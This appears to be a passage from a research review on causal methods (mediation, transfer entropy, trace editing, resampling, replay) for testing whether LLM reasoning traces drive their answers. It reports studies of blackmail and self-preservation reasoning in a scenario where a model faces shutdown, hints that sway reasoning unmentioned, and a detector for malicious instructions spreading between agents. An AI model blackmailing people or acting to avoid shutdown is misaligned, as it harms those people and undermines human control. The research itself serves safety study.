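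Even with only 40 dimensions, a single trace is too short to fit the model. A one-lag VAR would have 1,600 coefficients, but the average trace had about four transitions, so an analyst would have to pool many traces and assume that they all follow the same equations. Carson and Reisizadeh's results cast doubt on that assumption. A single linear model explained about 51% of the variation in the next state, compared with 68% for a model that switched between four sets of equations. The dynamics may therefore change partway through a trace, which GMA's constant coefficients don't allow.

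Traces also differ in length. One common solution is to compare them at the same relative positions, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did when they read activations at points such as 5% and 10% of the way through. This works for describing a trace, but it complicates a time-series test because one lag might cover two sentences in a short trace and twenty in a long one. The halfway point also depends on when the model stops, so it is unknown until the trace is complete. Steering usually lengthened the reasoning in their experiment, so a treatment can also change the time scale.

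Counting sentences from the start avoids that problem but creates another. Only long traces have a thirtieth sentence, and a model that is still reasoning by then may be less certain than one that has already finished. If the alert affects how long the agent reasons, then comparing thirtieth sentences with and without an alert means comparing mornings that also differ in other ways. Recording one forecast per turn, as in the shop, avoids both problems but ignores the steps within the trace.

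Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning. The action didn't depend on that summary, so a customer who edits it learns nothing about the original reasoning. The customer also can't restore the exact prefix of a step in the middle of the trace. The summary adds measurement error to a log analysis, and its omissions may not be random. For example, if it tends to drop ideas that the model considered and abandoned, the reasoning will appear to lead more directly to the action than it did.

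### Predictive measures on language

One way to avoid reducing text to a few numbers is to let a language model do the predicting. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use this approach to calculate semantic transfer entropy, a version of transfer entropy for conversations. A language model estimates the probability of one person's next message twice, once with access to the other person's earlier messages and once without. The measure is the average gain:

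log p(message | whole conversation) − log p(message | conversation without the other person's messages)

The researchers hide the messages by blocking the model's attention to them from the message being predicted, and they leave the rest of the conversation in place. They applied the measure to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The persuader's messages improved predictions of the other person's words by 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 bits in the opposite direction.

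Semantic transfer entropy doesn't measure persuasion, even when it is high. Messages containing personal stories had lower values, but the researchers warn that this doesn't mean the stories were ineffective. A story may change someone's mind without making the wording of their reply easier to predict.

Goodall and colleagues didn't study reasoning traces, but an analyst could apply the same calculation to a forecast and the order that follows, taking the whole recorded prefix into account. If a separate language model supplies the probabilities, the result still concerns prediction, because the forecast could improve that model's prediction of the order even if the agent ignored it. If the agent's own model supplies them, blocking its access to the forecast changes the computation that produces the order. The calculation is then an intervention, though one that puts the network in an unusual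 state.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) gives a theoretical account of the transformer as a nonlinear VAR whose coefficients change over time, and of next-token prediction as a form of Granger inference. On this account, a linear VAR with fixed coefficients is at best a rough approximation of how a trace develops.

### Predictive measures between agents

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) also uses transfer entropy, in this case to detect attacks in which a malicious instruction spreads from one language-model agent to others. The system estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and execution, and looks for influence that grows and spreads.

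The paper calls these estimates "causal influence" but defines the term as directed predictive information. If two agents read the same malicious document and one reacts a turn before the other, the first agent's behaviour will help predict the second's even if they never communicate. This may not matter for an alarm, since both agents are compromised, but disconnecting the first agent wouldn't protect the second.

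Series that change steadily over time can produce false links even without a shared document. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured transfer entropy between simple learning programs from separate runs that never interacted, so every significant result was a false positive. They tested significance with a permutation test, which shuffles one series many times and checks whether the original gives a higher value than the shuffled versions.

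Each program explored less as training went on, so its actions drifted over time. Shuffling a whole series destroys this drift, so when both series drift, the original predicts the other one better than the shuffled versions do. The test reported false links for 100.00% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another, when about 5% would be normal.

Leaving out the early part of training reduced the rates to 3.05% and 11.8%. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time, which preserves the drift, gave 5.25% and 5.50%. Block shuffling didn't work in every case, though. With four learners in the first game, the rate was still 9.80%.

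The programs were not language models, but reasoning traces probably drift too. Many start with a restatement of the task and end with an answer, so unrelated traces may appear to influence each other. Shuffling steps only with others at similar positions could reduce this error, but it wouldn't remove bias from an unmeasured confounder that changes from one step to the next.

### Has anyone applied GMA to reasoning traces?

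No published study appears to have fitted GMA to an agent's reasoning traces. Mahale observes more generally that research on which steps cause an agent's decisions has developed without reference to mediation methods.

It would be hard to choose the units for such a study. To estimate δ, GMA needs units that share δ but differ in how strongly the alert changes the forecast. Copies of one agent doing the same task might share δ, but they would all respond to the alert in much the same way. Giving the agents different tasks would vary their responses, but would probably vary δ too. In Datta and colleagues' experiment, the same model almost never changed its answer when selecting a tool, but did so on about three quarters of numeric problems. If an early decision drives both the trace and the action in tool selection, while the reasoning produces the answer in numeric problems, the two tasks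 are unlikely to share δ.

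## What happens when reasoning steps are edited or resampled?

An experimenter can copy the reasoning a model wrote under one prompt into a run with a different prompt. This makes it possible to measure natural direct and indirect effects instead of inferring them from logs.

### Moving a trace from one prompt to another

Take a model that answers multiple-choice questions. The treatment is a hint that favours one of the answers, the mediator is the whole reasoning trace, and the outcome is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. The experimenter runs the model with and without the hint, saves both traces, and measures the outcome for each combination of prompt and trace. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

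| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 80% |
| Prompt with the hint | 40% | 95% |

The natural direct effect is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points, and the natural indirect effect is 80 − 10 = 70. These sum to 100, but the total effect is only 85 points because the prompt and the trace interact. With the hint left in the prompt, the indirect effect is 95 − 40 = 55 points. The trace therefore carries 82% of the total effect without the hint in the prompt and 65% with it, so publishing all four numbers is more informative than publishing a single share.

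Moving the trace also removes the confounding that the hidden assessment causes in a log analysis. The experimenter chooses the trace, and the network recomputes its internal state from the new prompt, so any assessment the model forms before it reasons counts towards the direct effect. This works cleanly because the mediator is the whole trace. If the mediator were a single sentence, the sentences before it would be confounders that the hint also changes.

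Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. One kind of hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Another placed the answer in the question's metadata, and a third marked it with black squares, after worked examples in which the squares marked the correct answers. The hint always pointed to an answer that the model had not originally given, and the analysis covered traces that didn't mention the hint.

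With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for every model and question set, but its size relative to the direct effect varied. The direct effect was larger for Gemma 3 4B on two of the question sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. The metadata hint mostly acted directly, perhaps because it gives away the answer and leaves the model nothing to work out. The black squares hint mostly acted through the reasoning trace.

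A hint can influence a model's reasoning trace without being mentioned in it. For example, when one model was asked whether a coin could be transported along a sea of mercury, it reasoned that the coin would sink or get stuck, and answered no. When the question came with a hint from a professor that the answer was yes, the model reasoned that the flowing mercury would pull the coin along.

A cruder test gave similar results. Zaman and Srivastava left the hint in the prompt and replaced the entire trace with three dots. On one question set, this changed Gemma's answer in 45% of cases with the professor hint and 49% with the black squares, but only 19% with the metadata. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, changed its answer in 47 of 65 cases with the black squares on one question set and in none of 160 with the metadata on another. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence against mediation, because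 the hint is still in the prompt and may be enough to produce the same answer without the trace.

Qwen3-32B also had a negative indirect effect under the metadata hint. Reasoning traces that the model wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely when they followed a prompt without the hint. The hint's direct effect made that answer more likely, so measuring only the total effect would have hidden the fact that the two effects were opposed.

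### Where the influence enters

These experiments treat the trace as one block. Macar and colleagues transplanted progressively longer parts of it to find out which part carries a hint's influence. They asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model each question 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence in turn, added the part before the cut to the prompt without the hint, and let the model continue from there 100 times.

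The more of the trace Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often with the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning" and see it as a real but biased reasoning process, and only partly as a justification for an answer chosen in advance.

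The experiment does not give an average indirect effect, because the researchers picked traces that ended in the hinted answer. The reasoning in such a trace supports that answer, so it would probably lead the model to it even if the hint had played no part in producing the trace. A random sample of hinted traces would remove this bias. Comparing the selected traces with unhinted traces that reached the same answer would show whether the hint affected the reasoning in other ways. The selection can explain the high final rate, but not why the rate rose so gradually.

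### Edits that models ignore or repair

Other researchers change the text of the trace, an approach that goes back to editing tests by Lanham and co-authors in 2023. Fu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with random reasoning and found that the effect depends heavily on the task. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.4% on nine-digit addition, but from 81.6% to 4.0% on three-digit multiplication.

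Five ordinary models and five reasoning models were each tested on six tasks. The ordinary models met the criteria for a causal chain in 9 of 30 cases (30%) and the reasoning models in 19 of 30 (63%). The written reasoning had a significant effect in 53% of cases for ordinary models and 93% for reasoning models, including cases in which the misleading hint also changed the answer.

How a model was trained seems to matter more than whether it writes long traces. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were trained partly or mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and each met the criteria on five of six tasks. Three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces met them on three of six, no better than the best ordinary model. With so few models, though, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

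DeepSeek-R1 first writes a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter set of steps leading to its answer. On multiplication, replacing the thinking with random thinking lowered accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.8%, while replacing the steps with random steps lowered it to 65.2%. The researchers kept the original steps in place when they replaced the thinking, so they measured only its direct effect on the answer. The thinking could still have affected the answer through the steps.

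Khanzadeh reversed the logic of the first step in traces from an agent built on GPT-4o, then let the agent generate the later steps anew. A second model judged whether the new answer meant the same as the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of cases on general knowledge, 96% on science and 20% on mathematics. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but discusses results from 30 traces, so these percentages may rest on very few cases.

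In one case, the edit made the agent start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, and it still gave its original answer. Khanzadeh found that agents often noticed such a contradiction in a later step and went back to what they already knew. Khanzadeh concludes that the traces were a performance, but these corrections could also mean that an agent relies on a true statement in its reasoning and rejects a false one put in its place. A null result from an unnatural edit can therefore understate the influence of the original step.

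### Edits with a known correct response

Null results are easier to interpret when every edit to the reasoning has one correct consequence. Somov and colleagues tested twelve models on four benchmarks with this property. In a chemistry grading task, for example, the model marks each rubric item true or false and then gives a score. Each item has a fixed weight, so flipping an item changes the correct score. The other tasks were checking claims against a list of sub-questions, checking statements against a table, and predicting a program's output from a record of its variables.

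The researchers first checked whether each decision followed from the model's own rubric, list, query or record. They then edited this structure and checked whether the new decision followed from the edited version. On three of the four benchmarks, the share of cases passing both checks averaged roughly 20 percentage points lower than the share passing the first.

Larger models did not always follow the edits better. Qwen3-235B's predictions of program output matched its own record of the variables in 74% of cases, but matched the edited record in only 17%. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could probably work out the output from that. In the grading task, where the score is the sum of the rubric items, Llama 3.1 70B gave a score consistent with the rubric in 70% of cases before the edit and 77% after it.

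Models generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. This is discouraging for a doctor who wants to fix a diagnosis by amending a checklist. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because corrections applied only to cases the model had gotten wrong, and those may have been harder.

Telling the model to trust the edited structure gave mixed results. With the strongest instruction, the share of cases in which Qwen3 8B passed both checks rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Having an external tool do the last calculation worked much better. The model only had to pass the structure to the tool, and the gap shrank to less than 3 points in most settings.

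Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of the calculation, although for programs they think the tool blocked a shortcut. The tool also changes the causal structure of the task. Once the tool's output is the decision, the model can bypass the written structure only by copying it incorrectly. Similarly, if a program calculated the shop's order from the written forecast, the forecast would control the order by design. This would be a good way to build an agent people can correct, but it wouldn't show whether the forecast had controlled the order before the program was added.

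### Replacements that the model could have written

An on-policy edit addresses the objection about unnatural text more directly. The experimenter samples many continuations from the same prefix, keeps those whose next sentence has the desired meaning, and compares what happens afterwards. Because the model generated the new sentence itself, it is less likely to continue as if the sentence were a mistake.

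Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy edits in scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or expose private information. They added sentences that might restrain the model, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. Their effects on the final action clustered near zero. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the harmful action.

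The researchers also looked at the text immediately around each insertion. The table shows how the models responded in the blackmail scenario.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, plan unchanged | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled from the same prefix | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

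The models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other three kinds, but all four kinds changed the immediate plan at similar rates. Most of the difference in the final action must therefore have arisen later. A model may briefly follow a foreign sentence and then return to its earlier plan, so an experimenter who reads only the next few sentences could overestimate the effect of an edit.

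The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted sentences at random positions instead of the most influential ones. They also had an agent with access to the model's token probabilities write sentences, and these still worked less well than resampled ones, so a sentence's likelihood alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Resampled sentences may also fit the context better in meaning. One of them, "However, that's speculative", responded to the specific idea before it, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to almost anything. If so, the resampled and handwritten sentences differ in the doubt they express as well as in how they were inserted.

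In mathematics problems, however, handwritten sentences had more effect than on-policy (resampled) ones. The models ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones, which also changed the immediate approach more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

The better kind of edit also depends on the purpose. To learn what a step contributes to the agent's normal behaviour, an experimenter should compare it with other steps the agent might have written. A supervisor who plans to correct the agent by hand needs to know how it responds to sentences it would never have written. If these off-policy edits have no effect in tests, the supervisor's corrections may not work either.

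### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

Even an on-policy replacement can fail to remove an idea, because the model may express it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is the number of rounds of resampling that its idea survives. They resample from the sentence and look for its closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there.

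They applied this to a well-known blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an e-mail assistant at a company that plans to wipe it at five o'clock. Alex learns from the inbox that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader might take as the reason for the blackmail that follows.

The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail. The researchers measured a sentence's importance by comparing the outcomes when the sentence was present with those when its idea was absent from the rest of the trace.

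They expressed the difference as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If P(a) is the probability of outcome a without the idea and Q(a) its probability with the sentence, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × log[P(a)/Q(a)]

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, but it doesn't show which outcome became more likely.

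For sentences about self-preservation, the divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which is small. Suppose the only outcomes are blackmail and no blackmail, and half the continuations end in blackmail when the sentence is present. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.001 then means that removing the idea changes the blackmail rate by about 2 percentage points, and 0.003 means about 4. A change from 50% to 80% would give a divergence of 0.19.

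Self-preservation sentences were also the least resilient kind in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Inserting them, whether on-policy or off-policy, had almost no effect on blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan, such as e-mailing Kyle a threat to expose the affair, were more important. When the researchers removed a sentence only once and let its idea return, instead of keeping the idea out, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important.

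Keeping an idea out of the resampled reasoning can also introduce bias. Suppose that in half the continuations, Alex notices that the affair gives it leverage, writes a plan, and then blackmails Kyle, and that it would do so even without the planning sentence. If an analyst keeps only the continuations without a plan, none will end in blackmail, and the plan will look decisive. But the filter has selected the continuations in which Alex never noticed the leverage. Resampling only at the point where the idea returns reduces this problem, because everything before that point stays in place. The bias could have exaggerated the importance of plans. It is less of a concern for self-preservation, where the measured effect was close to zero and the insertions gave the same result.

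Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and do not claim that it rules out self-preservation as a motive. The prompt tells Alex about the wipe, so the model could respond to that threat without writing about survival. The experiment shows that the stated wish to survive had little effect on what the models did in this scenario.

### Steps that seem to do nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked for ineffective steps in ordinary mathematical reasoning. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately afterwards, and measured the change in the probability of its original final answer. They did this with the preceding steps intact, to test whether the model needs the step when it has the rest of the reasoning. They also did it with the numbers in the preceding steps changed, to test whether the step can lead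 to the answer when the rest is unreliable.

A step's score is the average size of the two changes, regardless of direction. The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, so altering it moves the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. An updated version of the paper includes recent open-weight models. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Even some steps in which a model appeared to check its own work had almost no effect.

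The test probably overstates how many steps are useless. The model has to answer immediately after the altered step, so the score leaves out any influence through later reasoning. A sentence such as "Let's solve this by substitution" may determine the next ten steps yet barely change an immediate answer. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the lower-scoring half of the steps from a finished trace largely preserved accuracy. But a finished trace already contains the results that those steps helped produce, so the steps may have been needed to write the trace even if the model could answer without rereading them.

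Small effects can also add up. If each of 100 steps moved the probability by 0.4 percentage points in the same direction, every step would count as decorative, but together they would move it by 40 points. The gradual influence of the professor's hint suggests that real traces can work this way.

Instead of changing the text, an experimenter can change the network's internal representation of it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, replaced the internal states at the positions of the reasoning text with states from a run without any reasoning. They then compared the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer with the fall after the same operation on random positions elsewhere in the prompt. Their measure of mediation is

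(fall from the reasoning − fall from random positions) ÷ (fall from the reasoning + fall from random positions)

with negative values set to zero. It was zero on both factual questions, which the researchers describe as near-total bypass of the reasoning. On three logic problems, it was 0, 0.37 and 0.56.

For a single measurement, a value of 0.56 would mean that replacing the reasoning lowered the log-probability about 3.5 times as much as replacing random positions. It doesn't mean that 56% of the effect passed through the reasoning. A value of zero can occur even when replacing the reasoning does damage, if replacing random positions does equal damage. The main experiment used only eight prompts and a model with half a billion parameters. The paper's text also gives a maximum of 0.375, although its table includes the 0.56. The results fit the wider pattern that models depend on written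 reasoning more for some tasks than for others, but they add little evidence for it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also intervene inside the network in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removing concepts that the network uses both when it answers directly and when it reasons first. They found that concepts with a strong effect on the answer did not always appear in the written trace. Internal edits avoid odd wording, but they can put the network into a state that no text would produce, so the objection about unnatural interventions still applies.

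### When the answer is already in the text

Positive results are ambiguous too. Suppose the shop's agent decides on an order of 150 as soon as it sees the alert, writes reasons that end with "I will order 150", and then copies the number from its own text. Changing the number in the text to 110 would change the order, so the text is a cause of the order. But the text only stores a decision the agent had already made, and the reasons before the number may have had no effect.

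Several of the designs above help separate storage from reasoning. An experimenter can cut a transplanted trace before it states an answer, as Macar and colleagues did at every sentence. If the early part shifts the final answer, the model can't simply be copying a stated answer. In the rubric experiment, the edited items implied a new score without stating it, so the model had to do at least some work to follow the edit. The experimenter can also let the model continue reasoning after an edit instead of forcing an immediate answer, so that it has a chance to reject text that conflicts with the prompt.

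Resampling before and after each sentence shows where a decision forms. Macar and colleagues applied this to a model that decides whether to interview a job applicant. They took eight prompts on which its decisions varied, generated 500 traces for each version of a prompt, and generated one continuation from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and defined a group's effect as the average change in the rate of "yes" decisions from just before a sentence in the group to just after it.

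The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its own effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Less conspicuous sentences had larger effects. In one prompt, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of "yes" decisions by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because it made clear that the decision was about an interview and not yet about hiring. In another, the remark that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points.

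The prompts paired the same résumé with different names. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear somewhat more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man. The correlation between a sentence's effect on the decision and this difference in frequency was 0.25. The name could therefore influence the decision by changing which considerations the model wrote down, even though models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason.

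An ordinary mediation regression, using only the sentences that appeared in the trace and the decisions that followed, attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to the sentences. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Such a regression can attribute part of the effect to sentences that only announce the decision, as well as to those that helped produce it. Placing traces written for one name under a prompt with the other name would measure the indirect effect by intervention.

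## Do predictive measures match the results of interventions?

The best check on a predictive estimate is an intervention on the same traces. A few studies come close to this comparison, but none of them runs a Granger test. Their predictive measures include formulas that forecast an agent's next move from its reasoning, scores based on the probability of an action, and language models' judgments of the record. Like a Granger test, these measures use a finished record without changing it. The studies can therefore show whether such evidence tends to match the effects of edits and replays. They can't show how often a Granger test would be right, because that also depends on the lags, the scoring of the text and the confounders in each log.

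### Lookahead that does not change the move

Prediction and intervention agreed in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLMs playing four-in-a-row. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read.

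GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the player had considered. Depth 1 contains the moves the player might make now, depth 2 the opponent's replies, and so on. In 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at depth 1 and 84% of those at depth 4.

The researchers then tested several formulas that predict the player's move from the tree by scoring board positions for patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. The myopic formula scored only the board immediately after each candidate move. The full-tree formula scored the positions at the end of each line of play, assuming that each side chooses its best option. Suppose a trace includes moves A and B. Move A creates a strong-looking position, but the trace includes a reply that lets the opponent win. The myopic formula predicts A, and the full-tree formula predicts B.

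The myopic formula fitted the moves better than the full-tree formula for all 13 models with enough data. Only the myopic formula was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree formula. A third formula gave the deeper positions an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model. This comparison resembles a Granger test because it tests whether extra information improves a prediction, but the extra information comes from the same turn's trace, not from past values of a series.

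Chen and colleagues checked whether their choice of board patterns had favoured the myopic formula. With a more general set of patterns, the myopic formula still fitted every model better. But the best weight on deeper positions rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of the models, so deep lookahead may have had some predictive value for those three.

For the intervention, the researchers removed paragraphs from the traces of three models and made each model choose its move again without further reasoning. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Removing only those changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The researchers then also removed either paragraphs about the chosen move or, as a control, paragraphs about the unchosen move discussed most in the trace. The table shows how often the move changed in each model.

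| Paragraphs about the move that stayed in the trace | Chosen move | Unchosen move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Only those about the move itself (depth 1) | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Those at depth 1, and those only about the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The control shows that a large gap in the trace doesn't by itself change the move. Removing everything about the chosen move often changed it, but most of this effect disappeared when the depth-1 paragraphs were kept. The deeper paragraphs made little difference, which is consistent with the myopic formula. When a trace contained several moves of lookahead, the model usually had not used the deeper lookahead to choose its move.

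The intervention alone doesn't rule out that deeper lookahead influenced the move. A depth-1 paragraph might include a conclusion from earlier lookahead, such as that a move is strong because it was shown to be safe. Keeping that paragraph would preserve the result of the lookahead even after the lookahead was removed. If this had happened, the deeper positions should have helped to predict the move, but they mostly didn't. The predictive evidence and the intervention therefore support each other here.

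Knowing which moves a trace considered improved predictions for every model, but this does not show that the text affects the choice, because a model might write about a move it has already chosen. Removing the paragraphs about the chosen move had a large effect, which shows that the text matters. It may matter only because it names the move, however, since the depth-1 paragraphs that restored the original choice also put the move's name back into the trace.

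### Step scores that barely match replay

Agreement was much weaker in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) compared two scores for an agent's steps with the effects of replaying those steps. The steps were actions, not sentences of reasoning, so the study provides only indirect evidence about reasoning traces.

To measure an action's effect, Zhang restored the history before it, executed either the original action or one of four alternatives, and let the agent continue to the end of the task. The effect is

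success rate after the original action − average success rate after the four alternatives

For one score, a larger language model acted as a judge and rated each action −1, 0 or 1. The other score came from the probability that a language model assigned to the action when given the attempt's outcome. Zhang compared each score with the replay effects using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

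The median correlation within an attempt was 0.114 for the judge and 0.019 for the probability-based score. The judge's correlation was small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0024), while the other score's could easily have been due to chance. The judge's correlation may still reflect general factors, such as the type of action or the stage of the task, rather than insight into particular steps.

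Zhang also tested whether the scores could find a good place to intervene in 30 failed attempts. At the turn with the lowest score, Zhang chose the alternative action that had succeeded most often in one set of replays, then measured its success rate in a second set. With the probability-based score, this raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. The gain over using the same procedure at a random turn was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from trying four alternatives and keeping the best one, rather than from the score locating the decisive turn.

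### How reliable is replay?

A low correlation with replay can mean that a score is poor or that the replay results are too noisy to rank the steps. Zhang therefore ran two sets of replays on the same 172 turns. Each set had five actions per turn and 16 continuations per action, for a total of 27,520 continuations across both sets.

The Pearson correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.736, but the Spearman correlation was 0.330. A few large effects can dominate the Pearson correlation because it depends on the sizes of the effects. The many small effects have much more influence on the Spearman correlation, which uses only their order.

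For example, suppose 10 of the 172 turns have an effect of 0.5, the other 162 have none, and two sets of replays each measure these effects with random error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both sets will rank the same ten turns highest, but their orderings of the other 162 will be unrelated. The Pearson correlation between the two sets will be about 0.58 and the Spearman correlation about 0.16. Such replays can identify a few decisive steps but not rank the rest.

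More continuations improved the two sets' agreement on effect sizes more than their agreement on ranking. As the first set went from 1 to 16 continuations per action, its Pearson correlation with the second set rose from 0.236 to 0.736, while its Spearman correlation rose only from 0.236 to 0.330. With 16 continuations, only 3 of the 172 effects had intervals that excluded zero, although Zhang's method produces cautious, wide intervals. The rankings were more consistent within attempts. Among the 150 pairs of turns from the same attempt with no tie in either set, 103 (69%) had the same order in both sets, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

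This noise limits how well any score can do. By the usual correction for measurement error, if two sets of replays correlate at 0.330, even a perfect score would correlate at only about √0.330 = 0.57 with either set. The original comparison with the judge was probably noisier, because it used only three continuations per action. On the 172 turns, the effects measured in that comparison had a rank correlation of 0.063 with the second large set, although a fresh set of three continuations reached 0.283. The judge's poor result in the original comparison is therefore weak evidence that it misjudges causes.

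The judge's median correlation with the second large set rose to 0.775, but Zhang could calculate it for only 13 of the 43 attempts because of ties. Those 13 attempts also gave 0.775 with the original three continuations, so the increase came from which attempts and turns were included, not from better measurement.

In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that search a codebase for the files they need to change. The researchers ran 1,901 continuations from 190 points in 38 tasks. About 5.3% of the estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, which is about the share expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

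A judge model and the replays picked different steps in 97.1% of episodes. He et al. had planned to use this figure as evidence against judges but withdrew it, because the two would disagree about that often if the replay results were mostly noise. They also found that how much the continuations varied depended mainly on the task, not on the step's position or tool. In about half of the replayed segments, every continuation gave the same result.

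Replays can also vary when nobody changes anything. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Running a task again from the start reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Restoring the recorded history up to a chosen point and regenerating only the rest raised this to 81%, but all three replays reproduced the failure in only 52% of cases. The temperature was zero throughout. A different outcome in a single replay after an edit may therefore have nothing to do with the edit.

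### Asking a language model which step mattered

Replay takes a lot of computation, so developers often ask a language model to read a failed run and name the step responsible. A common test of this is Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by multi-agent systems. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark counts a step as a decisive error if correcting it and rerunning the system from there would lead to success. The model must find the earliest such step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports a best accuracy of only about 14% on this task, but newer methods do better.

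| Method | Shorter, algorithm-generated runs | Longer, handcrafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, asked directly | 27–32% | 18–19% |
| Tracing how errors spread, with five different models | 40–52% | 22–31% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal states | 45.4% | 33.3% |

Jin and colleagues developed the classifier and also tested GPT-5.6 Luna. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the third method, in which a language model traces how an error spreads from step to step, proposes repairs and judges whether they would work. The paper calls these repairs "static interventions", but nobody runs the repaired agent, so the model only predicts what the interventions would do. More capable models were not clearly better at the task.

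On a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, the classifier reached 91%, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 26% for random choice. However, it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned patterns in how that benchmark's failures arise. A benchmark score also measures agreement with labels, not with the results of new runs. *DoVer* (2025) treats a model's answer as a hypothesis, edits the suspected step and reruns the agent to see whether the outcome changes.

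Detecting an error is easier than locating it. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, replaced one step in each of 450 correct mathematical solutions with an illogical step, and used three older models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini) as judges. The judges rejected the altered step 83% to 95% of the time when they saw it with the text before it. When they had to find it in the full solution, they picked the exact step in 56% to 68% of cases. The judges also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the intact solutions.

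Mittal and Arike test for "causality", by which they mean that a step follows logically from earlier ones. Models often ignore or repair illogical steps, so a judge could do well on this benchmark and still be poor at finding causes.

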